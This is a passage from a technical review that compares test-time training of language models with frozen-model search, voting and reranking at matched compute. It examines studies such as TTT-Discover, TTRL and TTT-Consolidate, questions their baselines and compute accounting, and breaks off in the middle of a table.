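Amer and colleagues' early-stopping method also optimises training and sampling together. They report that an early checkpoint of TinyLlama, a small open model, matched the finished model on a programming benchmark with 92% less training compute. However, the early checkpoint had eight attempts and the finished model had one. When both had eight, the finished model did better. The comparison suits a method meant to save total compute, but it does not show that the extra training was useless.

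How the model trains can also depend on how many attempts it will have. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) trained models with as few as 16 rollouts per prompt, using an objective that favours the best few answers over the average one. With best-of-512 at test time, these models scored 0.867 higher than models with standard training on a reward model's scale, though that may overstate the improvement in the answers. Still, an adapted system that trains to improve its average attempt may not be the strongest when it has hundreds of attempts.

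*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) gives a theory of when to switch from training to sampling. In its simplified model, the failure rate after k attempts falls roughly as k^(−β). More training data steepens the curve by increasing β, up to a limit set by the difficulty of the tasks. The best policy is then to train until the slope stops improving and use the remaining compute for attempts. The theory assumes a linear model, ordinary training and a perfect scorer, so we can't use it to determine how many gradient steps a TTT system should take. But it gives a reason to compare the slopes of the adapted and frozen systems' curves as well as their heights.

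### Budgets beyond the measured range

Two frozen models can score nearly the same at every measured budget and still differ widely at larger ones. Suppose that on half of a benchmark's tasks, one model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the other never succeeds, while both solve the other half easily. With 64 attempts per task, they solve 50.3% and 49.9% of the tasks. With 10,000 attempts, they solve about 82% and 50%. We could not reliably predict this difference by fitting curves to the scores at small budgets.

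Schaeffer and colleagues identify the underlying problem: a sample of n attempts can't measure a success rate below 1/n. Their remedy is to fit a distribution to the success rates of all the tasks, including how many tasks had no successes, and calculate pass@k from that. On simulated data, this estimated the power law's exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and also varies the number of attempts per task. If a and b are the fitted parameters and B is the beta function, the prediction is:

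pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

These methods use the data more efficiently, but they still assume that the unmeasured success rates follow the fitted shape. The answer in the two-model example would depend on that assumption. Real curves also don't always follow the usual law. Brown and colleagues found a poor fit for the smaller Llama model on MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems. On CodeContests, no model in the Pythia family solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts, so there was nothing to extrapolate from.

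Roberts and colleagues tested their predictions on 21 models trained for longer than the 85 used for fitting. Their two methods had relative errors of 2.8% and 8.4%, and both somewhat overestimated performance. They then extended their forecasts to 10²⁵ training FLOPs, about 390,000 times the largest run they had measured. The test supports modest extrapolation but provides little evidence that forecasts so far beyond the data are accurate.

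Power laws for repeated sampling don't cover search or TTT, whose curves can turn downward. Beam search's curve did so on Snell and colleagues' easy questions, and an adapted model can get worse with further gradient steps. A crossing beyond the last measured budget is therefore only a prediction. An evaluator who draws one should first check that a line fitted without the largest measured budgets predicts the scores at those budgets, and should make measured points and fitted lines look different on the plot.

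## Tasks whose attempts can be scored automatically

Some tasks come with a program that can grade any attempt, such as a timer for code or a checker for a mathematical construction. Frozen and adapted models can both use the grades, so these tasks suit a comparison of training with search. Two studies from early 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions, but they used very different forms of test-time training (TTT). Yuksekgonul and colleagues built TTT-Discover, which wrote a GPU program more than four times as fast as the best of 25,600 attempts by a frozen model. On a similar kind of task, Barnes found that best-of-n did far better than TTT, though the study's headline figures compare two different measures.

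### How TTT-Discover works

TTT-Discover works on one problem at a time and keeps an archive of past solutions. It repeats these operations 50 times:

1. Pick eight solutions from the archive as starting points.
2. Put each one in a prompt with the problem description, and sample 64 rollouts from each prompt, or 512 in all.
3. Run the programs that the model wrote and score the results.
4. Add the two best new solutions from each starting point to the archive, which holds at most 1,000.
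5. Take one gradient step on the whole batch of 512.

At the end, the system returns the best solution from any step. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, which suits a model that will go on to answer many questions. Here only the single best attempt counts, so TTT-Discover uses what its developers call an entropic objective:

J = log E[exp(βR)]

R is an attempt's reward, E is the average over attempts, and β controls how strongly the objective favours the highest rewards. When β is close to zero, the objective behaves like the average, and when β is very large, it approaches the maximum. Within a group of 64 attempts from the same prompt, each attempt's share of the weight is:

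wᵢ = exp(βRᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βRⱼ)

The gradient step makes attempts with large weights more probable and attempts with small weights less so.

A fixed β works poorly late in a run, when improvements are small. If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 2, setting β = 2 gives the best attempt 71% of the weight. If the rewards are instead 2, 2, 2 and 2.01, the best attempt gets 25.4% and the others 24.9% each, which gives the model almost nothing to learn from. TTT-Discover therefore recalculates β for every group so that the weights are always equally concentrated (their Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights is log 2). In both examples, the best attempt would then get 81%.

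To pick starting points, the system uses a version of PUCT, a search rule from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero. It ranks each solution by:

Priority = Q + (R_max − R_min) × P × √(1 + T) / (1 + n)

Q is the best reward that the solution has led to so far, or its own reward if the system hasn't started from it yet. P is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive. T is the number of starting points tried so far, and n is the number of times the system has started from this solution or its descendants. R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards in the archive.

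Suppose the rewards have a range of 1 and T is 99. A solution with Q = 0.9, P = 0.02 and n = 9 has a priority of 0.92. An untried solution with Q = 0.8 and P = 0.015 has a priority of 0.95, so the system tries the weaker solution next. If that attempt leads to nothing better, the weaker solution's priority falls to about 0.88.

### TTT-Discover against frozen baselines

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared TTT-Discover with best-of-n and with OpenEvolve, which searches with a frozen model and builds its prompts from earlier programs and their results. Each method made 25,600 attempts with gpt-oss-120b. Arrows show whether higher or lower scores are better.

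| Task | Best human | Best-of-n | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap ↓ | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an H100 GPU, microseconds ↓ | 1,371 | 5,390 | not run | 1,161 |
| TriMul on an A100 GPU, microseconds ↓ | 4,532 | 9,220 | not run | 2,198 |
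| AtCoder contest 39 ↑ | 566,997 | 554,171 | not run | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest 58, millions ↑ | 847.7 | 772.4 | not run | 848.4 |
| Denoising, blood-cell data ↑ | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Denoising, lung data ↑ | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The autocorrelation inequality tasks are to find functions that prove the tightest possible bounds on two mathematical constants. TriMul is a matrix operation in AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures. AtCoder runs programming contests. The denoising task is to remove measurement noise from data on gene activity in single cells.

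TTT-Discover beat both frozen-model methods, best-of-n and OpenEvolve, on every task where they were run, but the margins varied widely. Best-of-n's TriMul program took 4.6 times as long to run on the H100 as TTT-Discover's. In AtCoder's contest 39, best-of-n scored 2.3% lower than TTT-Discover, which would still have placed it fourth. On the minimum-overlap problem, best-of-n beat AlphaEvolve's previous record of 0.380924, and its improvement over that record was more than a third of TTT-Discover's. OpenEvolve came within 0.01 of TTT-Discover on one denoising dataset and 0.02 on the other.

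OpenEvolve's attempts were truncated, so its scores probably understate what search with a frozen model can achieve. The main comparison on the GPU and AtCoder tasks includes no frozen-model search. A later version of AlphaEvolve, which uses frozen Gemini models, scored 0.9610 on the second autocorrelation inequality, better than TTT-Discover, but the models differed and the budgets were not matched.

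In the denoising task, the best-of-n baseline may also have lacked information that TTT-Discover had. TTT-Discover started from MAGIC, the published program that produced the human scores of 0.64. Best-of-n scored 0.62 on the blood-cell data, below MAGIC's score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues usually start best-of-n from an empty or trivial solution. If they did so here, part of TTT-Discover's lead came from its starting program.

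### Training with and without state reuse

For TriMul on the H100, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. Four of these runs make up the two-by-two design that separates the effect of weight updates from that of search. The table gives the running time, in microseconds, of the best program from each run.

| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Earlier solutions reused |
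|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Updated weights | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training was useful here only when the model could start from good solutions. Reuse alone saved 3,292 microseconds, 79% of the full system's saving, while training updates alone saved 78 microseconds, less than 2%. Adding updates to reuse saved a further 858 microseconds and cut the remaining time by 42%.

Reuse accounts for 79% of the gain when the gain is measured as running time saved, but the share depends on the measure. Reuse during frozen search made the program 2.6 times as fast, and updates then made it another 1.7 times as fast. Reuse therefore accounts for 64% of the gain on a ratio scale, and for 46% when the gain is measured in runs per second, which the system's reward tracks.

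The training objective mattered as much as the decision to train. With reuse, ordinary training on the average reward reached 1,986 microseconds, only 4% better than frozen search. Training with a fixed β reached 1,484 microseconds. Replacing PUCT with a much simpler reuse rule made less difference, and that version reached 1,329 microseconds.

The paper gives one best time per setting and no measure of spread, so each result appears to come from a single run. The full system's official leaderboard time was 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,203 on the researchers' own timer. Differences of 1% or 2% among the runs without reuse are too small to interpret.

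The gap between 1,203 and 2,061 is much larger than any timing error, but chance can affect search results more than timing measurements. When later attempts build on earlier ones, one lucky program can improve everything that follows, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues mention an early lucky program in the run with the simpler reuse rule. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) repeated its baseline many times, with 100 runs for each Qwen model. On the second autocorrelation inequality, gpt-oss-20b's scores fell into separate low and high groups, so two runs of the same system on such a task could differ widely.

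The frozen search also used only a third to a fifth of the full system's compute. Its average and best scores stopped improving during the run, which suggests that more attempts of the same kind would have helped little. But the researchers did not extend the search past 25,600 attempts, and they acknowledge that further tuning could improve the versions with parts removed.

### Plain reinforcement learning on KernelBench

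Barnes tested a simpler form of TTT, without state reuse or the entropic objective, on KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast GPU programs for common machine-learning operations. Both arms started from a gpt-oss-120b model that Barnes had fine-tuned on 80 KernelBench tasks.

Best-of-n and TTT each made 320 attempts across five other tasks. An attempt succeeded if the program was correct and faster than the reference. Best-of-n made 64 attempts per task. TTT made 32 per task, took one gradient step on all 160 together, and then made another 32 per task with the adapted model. The matched budget therefore covered a single update to one adapter shared by all five tasks. Barnes also ran TTT for longer, mostly up to five steps.

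Barnes reports that best-of-n solved all five tasks and 90% of a larger set of 20, while TTT scored 30.6%. From this, Barnes calculates an "equivalent K" below 1, meaning that TTT did worse than a single attempt by the frozen model. However, the scores aren't directly comparable, because the 30.6% is a share of attempts and best-of-n's scores are shares of tasks.

For one seed, each of the five tasks had at least one success among its 32 attempts at every step. TTT therefore scored 100% on the same measure that gives best-of-n 100%. The tasks were too easy for this measure to distinguish the two methods.

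The per-attempt comparison depends on which frozen score is used. Barnes gives four success rates for the unadapted model on these five tasks, 31.9%, 37.5%, 39.8% and 53.3%, from different runs and numbers of seeds. TTT's three-seed average of 30.6% is below all of them, by 1 to 23 points depending on the score chosen. The main run's best checkpoint, at 42.5%, beats three of the four, and the run with a tenfold lower learning rate beats all four, at 55.0%. On the second set of five tasks, most of the gap existed before the first update, so training can't have caused that part.

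Barnes attributes TTT's poor results to "over-sharpening", in which the updates concentrate probability on solutions that succeeded early, most of them mediocre, and the model stops producing the rare programs that are much faster. This is possible and would especially harm best-of-n sampling from the adapted model, but much of Barnes's evidence for it is weak.

One piece of evidence is a rise and then a fall in performance, but the results are consistent with no change at all. In the main run, the success rate was 37.5% before training and 40.0%, 42.5%, 36.3%, 36.3% and 41.3% over the next five steps. Each figure is based on 160 attempts and has a standard error of about 3 points.

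Barnes also measured the model's negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less probable text, on 320 fixed programs as training progressed. Its correlation with program speed went from −0.20 to −0.28, and Barnes concludes that the model became more confident in its worst solutions. But as Barnes defines the quantities, a negative correlation means that the model tends to assign higher probability to faster programs, so successful training should make it stronger. Unless the paper has a sign or label reversed, this result is evidence against over-sharpening.

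A transfer test gives better support. After training on the first five tasks, the model's success rate on the second five fell from 17.5% to 7.5%. Training on the second five lowered the rate on the first five from 37.5% to 31.3%. The updates evidently made the model worse at other tasks. That matters for an adapter that serves several tasks, but much less for a method that resets the weights after each task.

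TTT-Discover used continuous rewards, including on a GPU programming task, although Barnes suggests that it succeeded because its rewards were sparse. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who developed it, leave sparse rewards to future work. For every application, they included a best-of-n baseline with the same number of samples as the full system. As Barnes says, they did not match total compute, but Barnes did not either. Barnes's TTT arm took about 60 minutes for its 320 attempts and one update, while best-of-n took 42 minutes.

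The TriMul runs suggest a simpler explanation for the difference between the studies. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested ordinary reinforcement learning without reuse, which is the version closest to Barnes's method. Even with 50 steps, its best program took 5,329 microseconds, almost the same as best-of-n's 5,352. Barnes's tasks also left little room for improvement, since the frozen model solved 99.9% of them within 16 attempts. Barnes acknowledges that the study does not test TTT-Discover's objective, reuse or larger budget.

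### Self-distillation and pass/fail scores

Scores such as running time show which of two working programs is better. A pass/fail test gives less information, and none when every attempt fails. Self-distillation gets a training signal from other feedback, such as error messages.

The method, which Hübotter and colleagues call Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), uses one model in two roles. As the "student", the model attempts the task from the original prompt. As the "teacher", it receives extra information, such as an error message or another attempt that worked, and assigns a probability to each token that the student wrote. In Barnes's version, the training signal for token x_t is:

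A_t = log p_teacher(x_t) − log p_student(x_t)

Training raises a token's probability when the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student did, and lowers it when the teacher assigns a lower one. A failed attempt can therefore provide a signal for every token, even if no attempt has passed.

Barnes ran SDPO on the first five KernelBench tasks. It succeeded on 26.3% of attempts when the teacher received feedback from running the program and on 30.4% when it didn't, compared with 30.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The version with feedback did worse in all three seeds. But these tasks had continuous scores, and the frozen model often succeeded on them, so the experiment is weak evidence about hard pass/fail problems, where error messages should matter most.

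The experiment shows why a method that needs fewer attempts may not use less compute. Best-of-n used about 313,000 tokens for 320 attempts. SDPO with feedback used 652,000 for the same number because the teacher also had to process every attempt.

By the usual counting rules, sampling takes 2N FLOPs per token, the teacher's forward pass takes another 2N, and training a LoRA adapter takes 4N. Each SDPO attempt therefore uses as much compute as four frozen attempts. If SDPO reached the same chance of success as best-of-n with a third as many attempts, it would use a third more compute. To use less compute than best-of-n, it would need fewer than a quarter as many attempts, and fewer still if the feedback were long.

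For equal access to information, the frozen arm should also see the error messages and have the chance to revise its attempts.

### Frozen search with the same model

The most direct control for TTT-Discover is its own search with the updates turned off. Liu and colleagues ran this control on three mathematical problems, along with a version in which the frozen model kept a written memory. The table also includes the other results for gpt-oss-120b. The TTT-Discover scores come from its original paper.

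| System | Minimum overlap ↓ | First autocorrelation ↓ | Second autocorrelation ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| TTT-Discover's search, updates off | 0.380945 | 1.50597 | 0.9537 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| TTT-Discover's search, updates off, with memory | 0.380862 | 1.50275 | 0.9608 |

TTT-Discover's search beat OpenEvolve on all three problems even without updates, so OpenEvolve was a weak stand-in for frozen search. Turning on updates improved all three scores further, but the frozen version with memory scored slightly better than TTT-Discover on each problem.

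The memory contains strategies as well as past mistakes. To form these strategies, the frozen model compares programs that raised the score with the ones they came from and groups the underlying ideas. In later rounds, it picks strategies that suit each starting point and writes instructions for applying them. Half of the new attempts must follow these instructions, and the other half are generated without this requirement.

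Liu and colleagues report that memory used 83% to 85% fewer FLOPs than TTT and took about half as long to run. This means TTT used roughly six times as much compute, whereas the counting rules give a ratio of three to five for training on the same attempts. Memory also needs extra model calls, which should make the ratio smaller. Part of the saving must therefore come from something else, such as shorter attempts or a different counting rule.

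Updates made less difference with the smaller Qwen3-8B. TTT-Discover scored 0.380932 on the minimum-overlap problem, compared with 0.380957 for its search without updates. On the first autocorrelation inequality, it scored 1.50525 with updates and 1.50524 without them.

Differences this small may disappear when the runs are repeated. Feng and colleagues ran TTT-Discover three times with Qwen3-8B, and it averaged 0.380995 and 1.50546 on these problems, both worse than the scores Liu and colleagues got without updates. The setups differed, for instance in how long each program could run, so this doesn't prove that the updates were useless. But it does mean that a comparison with the single published score isn't enough to show whether they helped.

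Feng and colleagues also tested SimpleTES, a search method that keeps the model frozen, runs several independent lines of refinement and reuses their history. The table gives three-run averages for Qwen3-8B, with a nominal 25,600 attempts per system. The Hadamard task asks for a 29 × 29 matrix of 1s and −1s with the largest possible determinant.

| Task | Best-of-n | SimpleTES | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
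| Minimum overlap ↓ | 0.381091 | 0.381006 | 0.380995 |
| First autocorrelation ↓ | 1.51032 | 1.50628 | 1.50546 |
| Second autocorrelation ↑ | 0.9318 | 0.9458 | 0.9463 |
| Third autocorrelation ↓ | 1.5081 | 1.4951 | 1.4935 |
| Circle packing ↑ | 2.63570 | 2.63597 | 2.63598 |
| Hadamard ↑ | 0.5554 | 0.5776 | 0.5809 |
| Denoising, blood-cell data ↑ | 0.6274 | 0.6958 | 0.6842 |
| Denoising, lung data ↑ | 0.6382 | 0.7118 | 0.6468 |

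On the six mathematical tasks, SimpleTES, which searches with a frozen model, achieved 83% to 97% of TTT-Discover's gain over best-of-n. It did better than TTT-Discover on both denoising datasets. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, SimpleTES was further behind on some tasks and achieved only 37% of the gain on the third autocorrelation inequality, though it beat TTT-Discover on Hadamard. These runs matched the number of attempts, so SimpleTES got no extra compute to match what TTT-Discover used for updates. Feng and colleagues do not report the spread for the averages and caution that differences between them do not establish statistical significance.

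ThetaEvolve also combines an archive of programs with reinforcement learning at test time. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran TTT-Discover with Qwen3-8B to compare the two systems. TTT-Discover got better bounds on both autocorrelation inequalities with fewer attempts (25,600 against 33,280). Both systems update weights, so the comparison can't show whether updating weights works better than searching with a frozen model.

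When Liu and colleagues turned off ThetaEvolve's updates on three tasks, the score improved slightly on the second autocorrelation inequality, from 0.9469 to 0.9474, but got worse on the third (from 1.493 to 1.519, where lower is better) and on Hadamard (from 0.576 to 0.571). Memory scored better than the updates on all three. In Feng and colleagues' tests with the 14-billion-parameter model, ThetaEvolve scored worse than best-of-n on four of the six mathematical tasks. Adding training to a search can therefore make it worse than sampling more answers.

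### Improving the updates or making them cheaper

Feng and colleagues built CURIO to address a problem much like over-sharpening. Training that strongly favours the best current solutions may steer the model away from ideas that would lead to better solutions later. CURIO adds a curiosity bonus to TTT-Discover. A small network learns to predict how the model's internal state will change after each token. When the prediction is unusually poor and the model didn't choose its most probable token, CURIO adds to the training signal for that token.

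With Qwen3-8B, CURIO beat TTT-Discover on five of the six mathematical tasks and tied on circle packing, where both reached the best known score to five decimal places. It also did better on both denoising datasets. The largest gain was on Hadamard with a 235-billion-parameter model, from 0.785 to 0.928. Feng and colleagues ran no frozen baseline at that size, so this result measures the benefit of the bonus but not of training over frozen search.

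CURIO also had a tuning advantage over TTT-Discover, which is the same system with the bonus set to zero and so had no equivalent setting to tune. For most tasks, Feng and colleagues chose the bonus strength from a sweep on the same tasks they report. The largest setting did worse than TTT-Discover on some of them. CURIO also used more compute per attempt.

As a rough check on whether long training makes a model's programs more alike, Feng and colleagues measured how much the programs differed in length, number of lines and characters. On the minimum-overlap problem, TTT-Discover's diversity score was 290 in the first quarter of the run, fell to 206 in the third and rose to 331 in the last. On circle packing, it fell from 294 to 158 and then recovered to 250. Neither run shows the steady collapse in diversity expected from over-sharpening, although programs can look different and still use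 the same idea.

Another approach is to use less compute for each update. *Evolving in Thought Space* does this by training only the small model that guides a larger frozen one. On a task of packing irregular shapes, training an eight-billion-parameter model to guide a frozen gpt-oss-120b scored 83.19. Training gpt-oss-120b directly scored 83.72 and cost more than twice as much. At equal cost, the guided system could have made more than twice as many attempts, which might have closed the half-point gap.

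The same study lists a score of 849.3 million points for SimpleTES with gpt-oss-20b on AtCoder's contest 58, slightly more than TTT-Discover's 848.4 million with the much larger gpt-oss-120b. SimpleTES's developers also studied a version that trains the model, so the model behind this score may not have been frozen. If it was, a small frozen model with a good search matched a large adapted one on a task where best-of-n with the large model reached only 772 million.

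## Reasoning tasks with no scorer at test time

A competition mathematics question has one right answer, but the model has no answer key during the test. It can sample many answers, but it has to return one without knowing whether it is right. A fair control therefore also has to choose its answer without the key.

### Voting, reranking and longer reasoning

Majority voting, reranking with a reward model and longer reasoning all meet that condition, so they are the natural frozen controls. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured all three on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that can answer directly or write a long "thinking" passage first. The table gives the percentage of AIME 2025 questions solved.

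| Method | Direct answers | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 10.0 | 35.7 |
| Vote over eight attempts | 15.4 | 45.9 |
| Best of eight, chosen by a 7-billion-parameter reward model | 18.4 | 40.3 |
| At least one of eight correct | 24.5 | 61.4 |

One thinking attempt did far better than a vote over eight direct attempts. Reranking worked better than voting for direct answers but worse for thinking ones, so an evaluator should test both. The strongest of these usable controls was voting over thinking attempts, which takes a lot of compute because each attempt averaged about 10,600 tokens.

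### Training on the model's own votes

In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the vote as a training signal. They sampled 64 answers to each question and took the most frequent one as the label. They then trained on 32 of those answers, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matched the label and 0 for the rest. They trained on one whole benchmark at a time for 10 to 80 episodes, with new votes in each episode.

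Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Surprisingly, training on labels chosen by vote works on AIME, even though the initial vote was right on only 37% of questions. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to "lucky hits", in which the label is wrong but most of the other wrong answers still differ from it and so correctly get zero reward. In their AIME run, 92% of the initial rewards were correct.

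Rewards can be this accurate and still reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose a wrong answer wins the vote with 17% of the attempts and no attempt is right. The rewards are then 83% accurate, but every positive reward goes to that wrong answer, so training on that question alone would teach it to the model.

Zuo and colleagues' main evidence against a simple voting explanation is that the adapted model's average attempt beat the original model's vote over 64 attempts on every benchmark they compared. But TTRL used far more than 64 attempts. If each episode covers every question once and training updates all the weights, the usual FLOP rules give:

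Frozen attempts per question, per episode = 64 + 32 × 3 = 160

| Benchmark | Episodes | Matched frozen attempts per question | Multiple of the 64-vote control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 10 | 1,600 | 25 |
| AMC | 30 | 4,800 | 75 |
| AIME 2024 | 80 | 12,800 | 200 |

(AMC is another mathematics competition.) These figures assume that attempts stay the same length, but TTRL shortened them, so the true multiples are probably lower.

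Raising the vote from 64 to 12,800 samples might change little, because a large vote settles on the model's most frequent answer. Brown and colleagues' voting curves were nearly flat after 100 samples. The study's more serious omission is a frozen arm that used the budget differently, such as for longer reasoning. Most of its models were limited to 3,072 tokens per answer.

The frozen baseline may also have been weak for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Zuo and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels. The frozen model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 22.3% of the hardest. Its answers were longest on the easiest problems, averaging 2,339 tokens. After TTRL, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, with answers averaging 624 tokens. A model that does almost as badly on easy problems as on hard ones is probably losing points by rambling or by failing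 to state its answer properly. Better prompting might recover some of those points without any training.

TTRL also helped models that had already learned to reason at length. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, however, a frozen Qwen3-1.7B with thinking rose from 50.9% to 67.9% on the same questions with a vote over eight attempts. The models differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but a small vote can produce a gain of about 17 points from that starting level without training.

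### Whether TTRL beats voting

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* proves that, under certain conditions, training on votes only makes the model's original majority answer more likely. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) starts from the probability p that an attempt gives the majority answer. If training fully optimised the reward before each new vote, p would become:

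p_new = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here β sets the penalty for drifting from the previous weights. With β = 1, the majority answer's probability rises from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way at each update, but it approaches the same limit, where the model always gives the original majority answer, whether or not it is right. A single attempt by the adapted model therefore becomes as accurate as the frozen model's majority vote, but no more accurate.

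The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes during training. The same study tested how often training changes an answer in practice by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on 25 problems, using a reward for confidence instead of votes. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

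Other results fit this account:

- *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) trained on 83 questions with three TTRL-style methods at TTRL's budget. None of the adapted models ended with an average attempt better than the original model's majority vote.
- On multiple-choice medical questions, *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) found that TTRL slightly improved single attempts and left the vote essentially unchanged. When the model had to write its own answers instead of choosing an option, accuracy rose steadily. With only a few options, many different mistakes lead to the same wrong choice, which can then win the vote.
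- *Phantom Gains* (2026) looked at problems that the original model rarely solved. Learning from a stronger teacher made 8 to 11 of them solvable per seed, and self-training 0 to 2. The self-training runs learned only from winning answers, whereas TTRL also makes losing answers less likely.

Strengthening the original majority on each question separately can't explain all of Zuo and colleagues' results. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's majority vote kept improving during training, and its average attempt finished more than 20 points above the original vote. One likely reason is that TTRL trains on the whole test set, so an update from one question can change the answer to another.

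*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* found this kind of transfer even when the labels were wrong. Training on 32 problems for which almost every initial vote was incorrect still raised scores on AIME 2024 and AMC. Those gains can't have come from correct answers. The model may have learned a general habit, such as finishing its answers or committing to its best guess. An evaluator can test for this by training on different unlabelled questions with the same compute. If the score rises just as much, the gain doesn't depend on training on the test questions.

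Training on a whole test set also makes a question's score depend on which other questions the benchmark includes, and how many. In the same study, training on up to 128 problems stayed stable, but training on 512 or more eventually collapsed, as the model's answers to the same problem became more consistent and less accurate. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to updates from different problems adding up because they share a direction. An assessor therefore can't use a result on 30 AIME questions to predict what would happen with one question or with 5,000.

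Labelled problems from outside the test set can add to the training signal from votes. *Learning on the Job* (2025) combined TTRL with reinforcement learning on relevant problems from a larger collection, and with Qwen3-8B the combination did best on every mathematics benchmark. Both methods update weights, so this result doesn't show how they compare with voting by a frozen model.

No comparison here gives a frozen model as much total compute as TTRL without restricting how that compute is used. TTRL's clearest practical benefit is that later answers take less compute, because one attempt can replace a vote. On AIME, training uses as much compute as 12,800 attempts per question, then saves 63 attempts each time a single attempt replaces a vote of 64. The savings would equal the training compute after about 200 uses per question, or sooner if the improvement carries over to new questions.

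### TTT-Consolidate at matched compute

TTT-Consolidate, the method in which Wu and colleagues train a LoRA adapter on eight solutions to a problem, depends on the adapter's starting weights. Meta-training finds these before the test. It takes a group of solutions, updates the adapter on them, and then measures how well the adapted model reproduces a solution written by a much stronger model, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. In symbols:

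θ* = the θ that minimises the average of L_outer(φ(θ, R))

Here θ is the adapter's starting weights, R is a group of solutions, φ(θ, R) is the adapter after training on R, and L_outer is the loss on the stronger model's solution.

Wu and colleagues tested this on ten mathematics and science benchmarks with 1,645 questions. They sorted groups of eight solutions into tiers by how many were correct. The "None" tier has no correct solutions, "Minority" has at most three, and "Majority" has four to seven. The table gives the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average scores and the compute used, which includes sampling the solutions.

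| Method | Total FLOPs | Minority (%) | None (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 18 solutions | 1.58 × 10¹⁵ | 22.6 | 0.0 |
| Best of 10, chosen by a reward model | 1.04 × 10¹⁵ | 24.5 | 0.0 |
| Best of 10, chosen by a model that grades reasoning steps | 1.04 × 10¹⁵ | 29.1 | 0.0 |
| Recursive refinement | 1.05 × 10¹⁵ | 17.9 | 5.4 |
| TTT-Consolidate | 1.05 × 10¹⁵ | 35.4 | 23.6 |

In recursive refinement, the frozen model starts with a set of eight solutions. It reads four at a time and writes a new one, until it has replaced all eight. It then repeats this with the new set.

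This comparison is more careful than most because it counts the weight updates as compute, gives the vote 50% more compute than TTT-Consolidate, and includes several arms with frozen weights. The updates use about a third of TTT-Consolidate's total compute, and sampling the eight solutions uses the rest. That total excludes meta-training.

### Solutions chosen because they were wrong

The zeros in the table follow from how Wu and colleagues built the None tier. Every solution in that tier is wrong, and voting and reranking can only return an answer that one of the solutions already contains, so only a method that writes a new answer can score above zero.

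Wu and colleagues sampled 40 solutions to each question from five models, then used the answer key to pick eight for each tier. Every question appears in all three tiers, so the questions in the None tier are no harder than those in the others. If those models solve a question in 30% of attempts, about 28 of the 40 solutions will be wrong, more than the eight needed for the None tier. Voting on those eight scores zero, while a fresh attempt still has roughly a 30% chance of being correct. A correct answer in this tier therefore doesn't show that the model recovered it from the failed solutions, since it might have solved the question without them.

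The same filter may explain why the voting score in the Minority tier stayed flat between 8 and 18 votes. If the ten extra solutions also came from a pool chosen to be mostly wrong, they were unlikely to help.

Choosing test cases where the baseline does badly also hides how much worse the new method might do on other cases. According to Wu and colleagues, voting is always right when at least four of the eight solutions are correct. Suppose half of all naturally drawn groups meet that condition, and voting scores 22.7% on the other half, as it did with eight solutions in the Minority tier. Voting then scores 61% overall. If TTT-Consolidate scores 35.4% on the difficult half, it has to score 87% on the easy half to match voting. A fair test would draw the eight solutions at random, report the overall score first, and then break it down by how many solutions were correct.

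### The missing vote over long reasoning

Wu and colleagues also ran the frozen models with thinking turned on and a limit of 16,000 tokens, giving them only the question. These runs are on average the strongest frozen baseline in the main results, but they do not appear in the matched-compute comparison. Every question appears in every tier, so their scores cover the same questions as TTT-Consolidate's.

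Averaged over the ten benchmarks, one long run of the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat TTT-Consolidate by 4.9 points in the None tier and lost by about 7 in the Minority tier. This average gives the 12 questions in Apex 2025 as much weight as the 800 in TheoremQA, so the table also shows averages that weight every question equally, calculated from the published scores.

| Model and average | One long frozen run | TTT-Consolidate, None | TTT-Consolidate, Minority |
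|---|---|---|---|
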